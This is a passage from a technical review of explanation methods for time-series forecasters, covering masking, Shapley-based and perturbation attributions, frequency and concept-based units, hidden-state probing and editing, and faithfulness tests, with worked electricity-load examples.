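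A last-value forecaster, by contrast, uses only its latest reading. If that reading is one standard deviation from the replacement value, closing its gate adds 1 to the loss, and closing any other gate adds nothing. Every penalty between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same mask, with only the latest reading open. Repeating the optimisation with several penalties can help show how influence is distributed. If the mask stays the same, the influence is probably concentrated, and if it keeps changing, the influence is probably spread out.

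Crabbé and van der Schaar fix the fraction of inputs to keep because masks with different penalty weights are hard to compare. They suggest raising the fraction gradually, so that inputs appear in order of importance, but the user still chooses the fraction. A mask set to keep ten readings will select ten for either forecaster, so the remaining error has to be reported with the mask. With ten readings kept, the squared error is (86/96)², or 0.80, for the averaging forecaster and 0 for the last-value forecaster.

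IB-Forecast shows the same pattern in a trained model. When Zheng and colleagues varied its penalty settings on three datasets, the budget set the share of open gates almost directly, while changing any of the other settings left the squared error within about 3% of its default. Forecast accuracy therefore had little influence on how many gates opened.

The number of highlighted patches reflects the user's budget, but their positions seem less arbitrary and can still contain information about the forecaster. Across 512 windows of ETTh1, the gates that opened were mainly those for the most recent patches and for the patch 84 to 96 hours back, while the gates for variables that hardly changed stayed closed.

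### Signed scores that cancel

People often add attribution scores together to make an explanation readable. For example, Nixtla's tutorial combines the scores from all time steps for each type of input when a plot becomes crowded. Opposite effects in the same group can then cancel, as they can within an hour in WinTSR.

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, reports this problem in a convolutional network that forecasts grocery sales. The network was trained on 174,685 series from the Ecuadorian retailer Corporación Favorita and uses 90 days of sales and promotion data to forecast the next 16 days. Kechyn first scored individual inputs with a gradient-based version of SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and summed the scores by group. For a product that was almost always on promotion, the promotion group could score nearly zero, so the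 model seemed to ignore promotions.

Kechyn's remedy is to reveal whole groups in sequence. Every input starts at its replacement value. The method then restores one group at a time, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and the promotions, and runs the model after each step. The contribution of group k is

f(mₖ) − f(mₖ₋₁)

where mₖ is the input with the first k groups restored. The contributions and the starting forecast add up exactly to the final forecast.

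Sequential revealing measures the group's combined effect directly, but it doesn't remove cancellation. In a linear forecaster with the same replacement values, restoring a group changes the forecast by exactly the sum of its signed SHAP scores. If those scores are 30 and −30, sequential revealing also gives zero. Apart from estimation error, it can differ from SHAP only if the model is nonlinear or the replacement values are different. The replacement values could well matter for a product that is always on promotion, because if SHAP's comparison windows also contain promotions, replacing one promotion with another has no effect.

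The order in which the method restores the groups also matters, as Kechyn acknowledges. Suppose the forecaster that predicts the higher of two peaks reads 1,250 megawatts for today and 1,200 for yesterday, and both replacement values are 1,000. If the method restores today's peak first, today's peak gets 250 and yesterday's gets 0. In the opposite order, yesterday's peak gets 200 and today's gets 50. Kechyn uses one fixed order. Averaging over all orders would give Shapley values for the groups, and with three groups this takes only eight model runs instead of four.

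Reporting positive and negative totals separately is a simpler way to keep cancellation from hiding an effect. When an analyst masks inputs one after another, Jang and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the forecast from each masking to the next. For the midnight forecast, which moved from 660 megawatts to 900, 850 and 870, this gives 240 + 50 + 20 = 310, compared with a net change of 210. The larger total includes the movement that cancels out in the net change, but adding it to the starting 660 no longer gives the final forecast of 870.

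Kechyn's preprint is limited evidence for how often such cancellation occurs. It has a single author, uses one dataset, and describes the near-zero promotion scores without reporting how many there are. Its main faithfulness tests cover 30 series. They also appear to rank individual inputs by their SHAP scores, so they don't directly test the sequential method.

The paper's other results suggest that many promotion effects really are weak. Among 40 series with promotions on 15–85% of days, the median ratio of the average absolute score on promotion days to that on other days was 1.02, and only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. Adding promotion data reduced the forecast error only from 0.6137 to 0.6102. The model also received only past promotions, so it could not use promotions planned for the forecast days, the most obvious reason for a future rise in sales.

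## Explaining a narrower question or a larger unit

A single input cell often has only a weak effect on a whole forecast, because many cells share the influence and each affects only part of the horizon. An analyst can instead ask about one property of the forecast, such as its peak, or about a larger unit of the input, such as a whole day of readings or a daily cycle. These effects are usually larger, partly because changing a larger unit changes the input more.

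A simple check is to compare the effect of masking a group with the sum of its members' separate effects. In the forecaster that averages 96 readings, suppose each of the latest 24 is 100 megawatts above its replacement value. Masking one lowers the forecast by about 1 megawatt, and masking all 24 lowers it by 25, so the group effect is only the sum of the small ones. For the forecaster that predicts the higher of two peaks, the joint effect was 250 megawatts, but the separate effects added up to only 50. This gap reveals that the model can still use one peak when the other is masked.

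### One property of the forecast

*PAX-TS* presents a method of the same name that changes the input slightly and measures how a chosen property of the forecast responds. The property can be the forecast's maximum, its trend or its value at one step. The method works as follows:

1. Run the forecaster on the original window.
2. Change one part of the window by a small percentage. The benchmark uses 1, 5 and 10% in both directions.
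3. Run the forecaster again and calculate the property for both forecasts.
4. Divide the change in the property by the distance between the two windows.
5. Average the results, reversing the sign for downward changes.

With π for the property and x′ for the changed window, step 4 gives

r = [π(ŷ′) − π(ŷ)] / dist(x, x′)

When PAX-TS changes a single time step, it also changes the readings around it, by amounts that shrink smoothly with distance, because an isolated jump would look unnatural. With the benchmark's settings, raising today's 6 p.m. load of 1,250 megawatts by 10% adds 125 megawatts to that reading and about 94 and 96 megawatts to the readings at 5 and 7 p.m. The method can also shift the window's mean, scale its variance or change the slope of its trend.

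An input's effect depends on which property of the forecast is being explained. For the forecaster that repeats the load from the same hour a day earlier, raising only today's 6 p.m. reading by 125 megawatts raises the forecast's maximum by 125 but its mean by only about 5, since the other 23 hours stay the same. Lowering that reading by 125 lowers the maximum by only 10, because the 7 p.m. forecast of 1,240 is then the highest. A maximum can therefore respond very differently to upward and downward changes, and averaging the two responses hides this.

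Dividing by the distance is meant to correct for larger perturbations, but the result depends on how the analyst measures distance. The table compares raising one reading by 100 megawatts with raising all 96:

| Forecaster | Readings raised | Change in forecast | Divided by the sum of absolute changes | Divided by the Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 96 readings | One | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
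| Average of 96 readings | All | 100 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| Last value | Latest | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Last value | All | 100 | 0.010 | 0.102 |

For the averaging forecaster, the sum of absolute changes removes the larger unit's entire advantage. The Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) leaves a tenfold difference, because it grows more slowly when a change covers many readings. Either choice is reasonable, but readers learn little from a ratio unless they know which distance it uses.

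In early experiments, the ratio stayed almost constant as the size of the change varied. The forecasters therefore responded almost linearly to small changes, and PAX-TS measured something close to a gradient. Like a gradient, it can miss the effects of larger changes.

### Six patterns in the benchmark

The benchmark covers seven forecasters, from a naive one to the foundation model TimesFM, on ten datasets with 20 past and 20 future steps. For each pair of forecaster and dataset, *PAX-TS* draws a map of how every past step affects every future step, and sorts the maps into six classes. An error of 1 in the table equals that of the naive forecaster:

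| Pattern | Cases | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last seasonal period only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Only the last time step matters | 24 | 0.96 |
| Regions of opposite sign | 5 | 0.29 |
| Almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative | 8 | 0.97 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |

A diagonal means that each future step depends on a past step a fixed distance back, as in a seasonal forecast.

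The datasets differ in how predictable they are, so the errors don't show that one pattern causes better forecasts. On exchange rates, none of the models did much better than the naive forecast, so relying on the last step may be the right strategy. A comparison on monthly rainfall is more informative because the models forecast the same data. MultiPatchFormer, a Transformer, showed diagonals at lags of 12 and 24 months and had the lowest error, while SegRNN, a recurrent network, relied mostly on the last step and did considerably worse.

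With six sizes of change, a map for the 96-reading load window takes 577 runs. The same maps can compare variables. On ETTh1, a Transformer's forecasts of two variables responded more strongly to a third variable than to those two variables' own past values.

### One horizon step at a time

NVExplain, the method from Li and colleagues, also produces a table of past lags by future steps, but builds it from the forecaster's internal states. It slides the look-back window forward one step at a time and records the internal vector Z for each position. The size of each jump is

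m_τ = ‖Z_τ₊₁ − Z_τ‖

A large jump means that moving the window changed the internal state a lot. The score for lag j and future step h adds up the jumps before the forecast time t, giving older ones less weight:

S(j, h) = Σₐ m_t₋₁₋ₐ × exp(−a/s_h), for a from 0 to j − 1

The constant s_h grows with h, so later forecast steps take in more history. A softmax then turns the scores for each future step into shares that sum to one.

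The jumps are the same for every future step and only s_h varies, so the differences between the columns come from a setting that Li and colleagues chose in advance. If a forecaster used last night's load for the next hour and last week's for tomorrow evening, the formula could not reveal the switch. The shares also can't show that all effects are weak, because they add up to one no matter how little the forecast depends on the window.

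The printed formula would also always rank the oldest lag highest, because no jump is negative and S can only grow as j increases. With equal jumps of 1 and s_h = 10, for example, the first three lags score 1, 1.90 and 2.72. But the published map for Weather concentrates on recent lags, so the code probably differs from the formula or counts lags in the opposite direction.

Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a foundation model, with 128 lags and 72 future steps. They replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset mean and counted a future step as a pass if its forecast moved enough, both relative to its size and compared with replacing random or low-ranked lags. TimeSHAP, one of the methods compared, estimates Shapley values for whole time steps. The last row shows how strongly MOMENT's internal state reacted to small changes in the input:

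| | ETTh1 | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, internal states only (% passed) | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain with surrogates (% passed) | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| TimeSHAP (% passed) | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated Gradients (% passed) | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Sensitivity of the internal state | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

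NVExplain was also faster, taking 2 seconds on ETTh1 against 20 for TimeSHAP and 52 for Integrated Gradients. The masking results show that its top-ranked lags matter as a group. But a method that favours recent lags selects neighbouring readings, and masking these leaves the forecaster fewer substitutes than masking scattered ones. Li and colleagues did not test whether NVExplain's use of internal states improves on simply choosing the most recent lags.

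The sensitivity figures are hard to use as a warning of low pass rates. Internal states were by far the least stable on ETTh1, about 20 times as sensitive as on exchange rates, yet ETTh1 had the highest pass rate. The surrogate version fits a separate sparse linear model to the forecasts for each future step, so its columns can reflect real differences between the steps. It passed less often on all four datasets.

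### Segments and groups of variables

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) enlarges the input unit in two ways. It groups variables that depend on each other statistically, then divides each group's history into segments wherever the group's distribution changes. Each resulting segment is one player in a Shapley calculation.

The test used a recurrent network that predicts load one hour ahead on ETTm1. The network's input has 128 steps of seven variables, or 896 cells, which the method reduced to about 24 units. The user can no longer separate the variables in a group or the hours in a segment.

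Kim and Park made the test fairer by masking the same fraction of cells for every method. They spread each unit's score evenly over its cells, masked the highest-scoring cells first and measured how much the forecast error rose. Their method scored 26.5, against 24.4 for Le Nguyen and Ifrim's sliding windows, 14.9 for single time steps and 10.3 for single cells. The larger effect therefore doesn't come from masking more cells, but it could still come from masking related cells together, which removes duplicated information along with the original.

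Other comparisons suggest that the choice of groups matters. Random groups did worse than the same number of groups based on dependence. In a separate run on ETTm1, treating each variable separately lowered the score from 25.9 to 18.2, and replacing the data-driven segments with the same number of fixed ones lowered it to 23.3. But Kim and Park gave all methods the same number of model runs, which makes 24 scores easier to estimate than 896. The method also did best in their synthetic test, but they acknowledge that the test may favour it because the patterns were built from groups and segments.

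Le Nguyen and Ifrim's method also spreads a unit's score over its cells, which can make a strong effect look weak again. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends this because it keeps the total correct. If today's 24 readings together score 120 megawatts, each hour gets 5. But those 5 megawatts are a share of the day's score, and masking one hour wouldn't necessarily move the forecast by 5. A chart with one bar for the day avoids this misunderstanding.

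### Frequency bands

Many forecasters rely on cycles, and *FreqLens* (2026) points out that scores for individual time steps can't directly identify periodic patterns. An analyst can instead split the window into waves of different frequencies, remove one and run the forecaster again.

Suppose electricity load follows a daily wave that peaks at 6 p.m., 200 megawatts above a mean of 1,000. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's 6 p.m. load by averaging the last four 6 p.m. readings. Replacing one of those readings with 1,000 lowers the forecast by 50 megawatts, while removing the daily wave from all four lowers it by 200. The larger effect is the sum of the four small ones, but it directly shows whether the daily cycle matters to the forecast.

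But a large effect for a frequency doesn't prove that the forecaster recognises the cycle. In the same window, the last reading, at 11 p.m., is 1,052 megawatts. Removing the daily wave changes it to 1,000. This lowers a last-value forecaster's prediction by 52 megawatts, even though that forecaster uses no earlier readings.

Some forecasters weight frequency bands as part of their computation. In *FreqMoE* (2025), the low and high bands had some weight on ETTh1, and the middle band had very little. On Weather, the low and middle bands had large weights. These weights don't measure effects on the forecast, because even a heavily weighted band changes the forecast little if the input window contains hardly any signal at those frequencies.

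Using frequencies means giving up precision in time. Over the full 96 hours, an analyst can separate a 24-hour cycle from a 32-hour one but can't say on which day the cycle mattered. Analysing each day separately identifies the day, but 24 hours are too short to separate the two cycles. Wavelets vary this trade-off, giving precise timing for fast changes and precise frequencies for slow ones.

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) learns masks over time-frequency representations. In a synthetic test with known tones, 97% of the components it ranked highest were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE, which averages over random masks, and 84% for layer-wise relevance propagation. On real speech and sleep recordings, no method was best on every measure. Restoring the components that FreqRISE ranked highest in the sleep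 data brought the average probability of the true class to 0.95, although the classifier was right only 80% of the time. Partly masked signals can therefore lead a model to give the true class a higher probability than the real signal does. The experiments covered only classifiers, so they don't show how well the masks would explain a forecast.

### Concepts learned from the series

Time segments and frequencies are units the analyst defines, while a sparse autoencoder learns its units from data. It is a network that rewrites its input as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from that list.

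*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the input series and calls its features concepts. Training also requires the forecaster to give nearly the same output for the reconstructed series as for the original. The method does not need access to the forecaster's internal states, so the concepts describe the series, and the forecaster may not represent them in the same way.

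To test an explanation, they set the relevant concepts to zero, reconstruct the window and measure the squared change in the forecast:

F = ‖f(x) − f(x̃⁻)‖²

where x̃⁻ is the reconstruction without those concepts. For PatchTST on ETTh1, TimeSAE scored 2.12, compared with 1.90 for the next best method and 1.00 for Integrated Gradients. On ETTh2, it scored 2.09, compared with 1.70 for the next best.

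A higher score could reflect a larger change to the input. Setting one concept to zero can change the whole input window, and Oublal and colleagues don't match the size of that change across methods. The formula also compares the new forecast with the forecast for the original window, so reconstruction errors count as an effect even if no concept has been removed. Comparing the new forecast with the forecast for the full reconstruction would avoid this.

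One result suggests that reconstruction error is not the main reason for the high scores. On synthetic data, dropping the requirement to preserve the forecaster's output lowered the score from 2.12 to 1.31. If poor reconstructions were inflating the score, it should have risen. This result doesn't show whether the concept removals were larger.

### Features inside the forecaster

*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of PatchTST, so the autoencoder's features describe the model's internal computation. Some features are shared by all variables, and others are specific to one variable. On ETTh1, two shared features rose with the steepness of the series (correlations of 0.74 and 0.72), and two variable-specific features rose with volatility (0.60 each).

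Liu and Xie set one feature to zero, passed the reconstructed state through the rest of the unchanged forecaster and measured how far the forecast moved. They measured this from the forecast for the full reconstruction, which removes the problem with TimeSAE's score. They also deleted a control feature that was active about as often but tracked the physical pattern less closely. The table shows how many times further the forecast moved for the selected feature than for its control:

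| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Variable-specific features | 2.97 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

The shared features therefore had about twice the effect of their controls. But two features can be active equally often and still differ in strength, and deleting the stronger one changes the hidden state more. Using controls whose deletion changes the hidden state by the same amount would rule out this explanation. The test also used only 12 strongly activating examples per feature and one trained autoencoder per dataset.

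On ETTh1, about 231 of the 2,048 features were active for each patch of input, so influence can be spread thinly over features, as it is over readings.

### Parameters that models encode but hardly use

A model can contain information that barely affects its forecast. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. They generated pairs of histories that had the same random noise but differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of a cycle. The difference between the two histories' futures showed how the forecast should change.

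In their results, a response of 1 means the model matches a reference forecaster that knew the process behind the series, 0 means no response in the right direction, and a negative number means a response in the wrong direction. In 42 of the 63 combinations of model and parameter, a linear probe recovered the parameter from the hidden states almost as well as the reference allowed, but the median forecast response over all 63 was 0.46.

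Three models responded to a linear trend in the wrong direction. Timer-XL's response was −0.82, although a probe recovered the slope from its hidden states almost perfectly. The histories were realistic for the process and the correct change was known, so these weak and reversed responses come from the models and not from the test. An attribution method would be unfaithful if it reported that these models used the trend strongly and correctly.

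Yang and colleagues also checked whether window normalisation was hiding a correct response. When they kept the mean and standard deviation from the first history of each pair, Timer-XL's response fell further, to −2.40. A control that changed only the amplitude of the series explained almost all of that fall, so they found no sign of a hidden correct response.

TimesFM-3 showed the opposite pattern. Its trend response was 1.01, but a probe of its hidden states recovered the slope poorly (0.37). The model removes strong trends before its Transformer layers and adds them back to the forecast. Someone who examined only those layers would miss the trend's strong effect on the forecast.

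The results also depend on the background series. When Yang and colleagues added strong artificial trends to real windows, the overall response was −0.62 on ETTh1 and 0.89 on Electricity.

### Editing hidden states, and the side effects

Yang and colleagues edited the models' hidden states to test whether the models could produce the correct response at all. They used gradients to calculate a small edit that should change the forecast by the right amount, then ran the remaining layers. The median response was 1.00. This shows what the later layers can produce, but not what the models normally do, because they calculated the edit from the desired answer.

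Changing the input moved the hidden states in almost unrelated directions, and 99.6% of that movement had no first-order effect on the forecast. A random change to a hidden state with thousands of dimensions could give a similar figure, because a 16-step forecast can respond to at most 16 independent directions.

They also predicted edits from the original hidden state without using the answer for that series. The table compares the median errors and side effects for a subset of models and parameters. Side effects are the largest unintended change in the forecast's variance, step-to-step movement or autocorrelation, on a standardised scale:

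| Change | Error in the intended response | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Edit calculated from the answer, limited to shared directions | 0.21 | 0.030 |
| Edit predicted from the hidden state | 0.64 | 0.177 |
| Random edit of equal size | 1.00 | 0.423 |
| Same direction for every series | 1.12 | 0.155 |
| Changing the input | 1.10 | 0.325 |

The random edits serve as a control, which most of the other studies lack. They were as large as the predicted edits but did worse on both measures, so the size of the edit can't explain why the predicted edits did better. The side effects of the predicted edits generally grew with the horizon, so an edit that works for the next few hours may distort a longer forecast.

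In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, and transplanted its hidden states between real series. Probes recovered a series' sampling frequency better from Toto's hidden states (a score of 0.77) than from the raw window (0.63). For the number of variables, the raw window was far better (0.96) than the hidden states (0.47). A successful probe may therefore reveal only what was already obvious in the input.

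They then took calm series and replaced 25, 50 or 100% of a late layer's state with the state from a series about to have a large burst. The control used the state from a randomly chosen series instead. The probe's prediction of future bursts rose, but at every level of replacement, the forecast was burstier than the control forecast in fewer than half of the cases on average. This comparison is less exact because the random series could have differed from the bursty ones in other ways. With more closely matched series in MOMENT, replacing the state again changed the probe's prediction but didn't consistently improve the forecast.

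## What faithfulness tests have found

Real data don't include correct attribution scores, so most faithfulness tests mask the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the forecast changes. If it hardly changes, either the explanation missed the inputs that matter or no small group of inputs matters much, and published comparisons often can't distinguish these cases. They also use the same masking as many of the methods they compare, which can determine which method scores best.

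### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is how far the forecast moves when the test masks the k top-ranked inputs. Sufficiency is how far it moves when the test masks everything else:

comp(k) = d( f(x), f(x without the top k) )

suff(k) = d( f(x), f(x with only the top k) )

Here d is a distance between two forecasts, such as the mean absolute difference over the horizon. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

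The small forecaster from the load example predicts 1,200 megawatts for 6 p.m. tomorrow, or 1,020 if all three readings are 1,000. Suppose one explanation ranks today's 6 p.m. reading first and another ranks the 11 p.m. reading first. With k = 1 and 1,000 as the replacement value, the results in megawatts are:

| Top-ranked reading | Forecast without it | Comprehensiveness | Forecast with only it | Sufficiency |
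|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's 6 p.m. | 1,050 | 150 | 1,170 | 30 |
| 11 p.m. | 1,230 | 30 | 990 | 210 |

The test correctly ranks the explanation that starts with today's 6 p.m. reading higher. Dividing by 180, the shift when all three readings are masked, makes results comparable across forecasters. The better explanation then has a comprehensiveness of 0.83 and a sufficiency of 0.17. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency can serve as a single score, which is 0.67 for the better explanation and −1.00 for the worse one.

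Both measures depend on k, the number of inputs an explanation lists. An explanation that lists every input has perfect sufficiency, so a fair comparison uses the same k for each method.

### A perturbation curve for regression

*Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* adapts a measure from text classification. The test masks the top input, then the top two, and so on up to K, and averages the changes over these steps and over the horizon:

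AOPCR = (1/HK) Σₕ Σₖ [ ŷₕ(x) − ŷₕ(x without the top k) ]

AOPCR stands for "area over the perturbation curve for regression". In the small forecaster, masking today's 6 p.m. reading lowers the 6 p.m. forecast by 150 megawatts, and masking yesterday's as well brings the total drop to 210 megawatts. With K = 2, the AOPCR for that hour is 180.

The paper's AOPCR keeps the sign of the change in the forecast, so the paper tests inputs that raise the forecast separately from those that lower it. Islam and Fox also use the name AOPCR for a version with absolute changes, so two AOPCR figures may not be comparable.

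The 2020 paper also measures what percentage of the inputs the test has to mask, in ranked order, before the forecast changes by 10%. A lower percentage is better. The table shows results for hourly electricity consumption, with 168 past hours, 12 future hours and K = 10. The target is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the rankings start with the inputs that raise the forecast most:

| Forecaster | Explanation | AOPCR | Inputs masked for a 10% change |
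|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | SHAP | 0.114 | 14% |
| Recurrent network | Masking one cell at a time | 0.086 | 13% |
| Boosted decision trees | SHAP | 0.071 | 35% |
| Boosted decision trees | Masking one cell at a time | 0.063 | 48% |
| Small feed-forward network | SHAP | 0.001 | 64% |
| Small feed-forward network | Masking one cell at a time | 0.003 | 88% |

For the two neural networks, which explanation scores better depends on the measure. AOPCR covers only the ten top-ranked inputs out of about 1,000, while the other measure usually covers many more.

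The measured effects differ more between forecasters than between explanations. Changing ten inputs moved the recurrent network's forecast by 11% of the target's range, about 40 times as far as the feed-forward network's. Both networks predicted the same 12 real-valued steps from the same data, so the output type can't explain the gap. The feed-forward network was also much less accurate, and it may have learned to use its inputs less.

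On daily sales from Rossmann, a chain of drug stores, the effects were weak partly because masking one cell at a time missed inputs that had a clear joint effect. The ten inputs selected this way moved the feed-forward network's forecast by only 0.003, while the ten that SHAP selected moved it by 0.037.

### Eleven methods on five forecasters

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on five forecasters, from the linear DLinear to CALF, which adapts a language model. Each window of the electricity and traffic data had 480 cells. They masked the top 5, 7.5, 10 and 15% of cells and averaged the results.

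WinTSR had the best average rank on both datasets, and masking one cell at a time came second. The methods that learn a mask did badly. On traffic, ExtremalMask, ContraLSP (a newer mask-learning method) and Dynamask took the last three places. On electricity, Dynamask was last and the other two were in the lower half. The table gives the results for iTransformer, the most accurate of the forecasters:

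| Method | Electricity: comp. | Electricity: suff. | Traffic: comp. | Traffic: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 21.3 |
| Masking one cell at a time | 10.7 | 16.3 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| ContraLSP | 6.0 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 27.1 |
| ExtremalMask | 5.4 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 27.0 |
| Dynamask | 3.9 | 20.5 | 3.8 | 27.9 |

Islam and Fox describe these scores as mean absolute changes in the forecast but give no unit. The data are standardised, and the forecasters' mean absolute errors are between 0.24 and 0.39, so a change of 16 standard deviations is hardly possible. The scores are probably multiplied by 100. If so, masking up to 72 of WinTSR's highest-ranked cells at a time moved the electricity forecast by about 0.13 standard deviations. This is about half of iTransformer's average forecast error, so even masking dozens of top-ranked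 cells together had a modest effect.

Integrated Gradients had the best comprehensiveness of all eleven methods for iTransformer on both datasets, but its sufficiency was the worst of all on electricity and about average on traffic. This can happen when input cells have opposite effects. Suppose two cells each raise a forecast by 100 megawatts and two others each lower it by 100. An explanation that selects the two raising cells has a comprehensiveness of 200, because masking them lowers the forecast by 200. Its sufficiency is also 200, because masking the other two raises the forecast by 200. An explanation that selects one cell of each kind scores zero on both measures. Reporting only comprehensiveness would hide the first explanation's poor sufficiency.

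Sufficiency has a further problem here because it requires replacing 85–95% of the window with random draws. The forecaster then receives a few real readings surrounded by noise, and the noise causes some of the resulting shift in the forecast, whichever readings the explanation kept.

Islam and Fox also retrained iTransformer with shorter windows and tested WinTSR again. On electricity, WinTSR's comprehensiveness was 17.9 with 24 hours of history, 14.9 with 48 and 12.7 with 96. The test masked the same percentages each time, so the longest window had four times as many masked cells as the shortest, but masking them changed the forecast less. On traffic, the score hardly changed, from 11.4 to 10.8, even though four times as many cells were masked. These results are consistent with influence being spread across many cells, but each window length had its own trained forecaster, and these may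 differ in other ways.

### Native and post-hoc explanations at equal size

Zheng and colleagues compared IB-Forecast's native explanation with post-hoc methods and with the native explanations of three other forecasters. They used 1,024 windows from each dataset and a 96-step horizon. For each window, every explanation could select as many inputs as IB-Forecast's gates had opened, about 14–20% on average. The score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both divided by the shift when every input is masked:

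| Explanation | Forecaster explained | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own mask | IB-Forecast | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Masking one patch at a time | IB-Forecast | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ExtremalMask | IB-Forecast | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
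| Random ranking | IB-Forecast | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 |
| Exact linear contributions | DLinear | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Contributions of patches | PatchDecomp | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Attention and variable weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

IB-Forecast's high score follows largely from its design. The test replaces a masked reading with its usual seasonal value at the window's level, which is also how the network treats a closed patch. If the gates stayed the same during the test, masking the open patches would leave the forecasting network with only zeros, just as masking the whole window would, so comprehensiveness would be 1. Masking the closed patches would change nothing, so sufficiency would be 0. Any forecaster of this design would then get a perfect score of 1, whichever patches it chose. The measured scores are below 1 because masking changes the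 gate network's input, so it opens different patches.

Tests of IB-Forecast with parts removed show that the score is a poor measure of an explanation's usefulness. The version without a budget term scored 1.00, although its explanation excluded nothing. The version without the seasonal profile also scored 1.00 after rounding, but its forecasts were clearly worse. With soft gates, the score fell to 0.62.

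The comparison tested the post-hoc methods on a forecaster trained to use few inputs. A short list of inputs can reproduce that forecaster's output, so the test measured only whether a method finds the right list. An ordinary dense forecaster may have no such list. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how well these methods would explain PatchTST or a foundation model, or whether a native explanation would do better there.

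The learned masks' low scores are surprising, because Zheng and colleagues gave Dynamask the test's own replacement values and ran 500 optimisation steps. They conclude that searching for a mask after training can't recover a sparse computation that training built in. The scores may also be low because both methods optimised their masks against a soft version of the gates, since learning a mask requires gradients and the 0-or-1 gates don't provide them. A mask that works well with the soft gates may fail on the actual forecaster, which uses the 0-or-1 gates. Masking one patch at a time was run on the real gates and did much better.

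The negative scores for PatchDecomp and the Temporal Fusion Transformer mean that masking the selected inputs moved the forecast less than masking all the others. A negative score can still be better than that of random selection, which scored between −0.55 and −0.68 on IB-Forecast. PatchDecomp's attention can shift to other patches during masking, so its contributions need not match these measured effects. For the Temporal Fusion Transformer on ETTh1, masking all but the selected inputs shifted the forecast 2.28 times as much as masking every input.

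### Why an exact explanation can score low

DLinear's forecast is a weighted sum of past readings, so Zheng and colleagues could take its explanation directly from the weights, without approximation. The explanation still scored only 0.39 on ETTh1 and 0.84 on Weather. They say this is because DLinear spreads influence over the whole window, so a small selection of inputs can't reproduce the forecast.

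The forecaster that averages 96 readings is the extreme case. Suppose every reading is the same distance above its replacement value and the test selects 13 of them, about 14%. Masking those 13 moves the forecast by 13/96 of the full distance, and masking the other 83 moves it by 83/96. The score is

13/96 − 83/96 = −0.73

Squared distances give the same result. Every choice of 13 readings, including a random one, scores −0.73, so that is the best possible score. A reader who took this score as evidence against the explanation would reject a correct description of the model.

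The figures for DLinear suggest that the test squares the distances. In a linear forecaster, the shift from masking the selected inputs and the shift from masking the others add up to the total shift. If the test used ordinary distances, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would therefore sum to at least 1. On ETTh1 they are 0.59 and 0.20, a total of 0.79, which is possible only if the distances are squared or similarly transformed. If they are squared, a sufficiency of 0.20 means that the forecast from the selected inputs was typically about 45% of the full distance from the original. Squaring makes small shifts look even smaller, since a tenth of the full distance counts as a hundredth.

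A long horizon can lower the score even if every future step has one strong input. One example is the forecaster that repeats the load from the same hour a day earlier, with a 24-hour horizon and all readings equally far from their replacement values. Each of the latest 24 readings determines one hour of the forecast, and the 72 older ones have no effect. Selecting 13 of the latest 24 readings reproduces 13 hours and misses 11, so the score is 13/24 − 11/24 = 0.08. If each hour were tested separately, selecting the one reading that determines it would give a perfect score of 1.

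An exact explanation can therefore score low because influence is spread over many readings or because different forecast steps depend on different readings. Both could be true of DLinear's 96-step forecasts. Scores for individual steps would distinguish the two causes, but the published comparison gives only one score for the whole horizon.

### Signed Shapley rankings and forecast error

Zhao and colleagues tested TempShap in a different way, by measuring how masking affects accuracy. They computed scores on 24 windows, averaged them into one ranking of the cells, and then deleted cells in that order in 24 other windows, a tenth of the cells at a time. The share of the forecaster's performance that remains after step j is

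Uⱼ = [ P(j) − P(none) ] / [ P(all) − P(none) ]

where P is the negative mean squared error with the remaining cells, with no cells, or with all of them. The deletion score gives more weight to early losses:

S = Σⱼ 0.8^(j−1) (Uⱼ₋₁ − Uⱼ)

A ranking scores 1 if it destroys all the performance at the first step, and about 0.45 if performance falls evenly over the ten steps.

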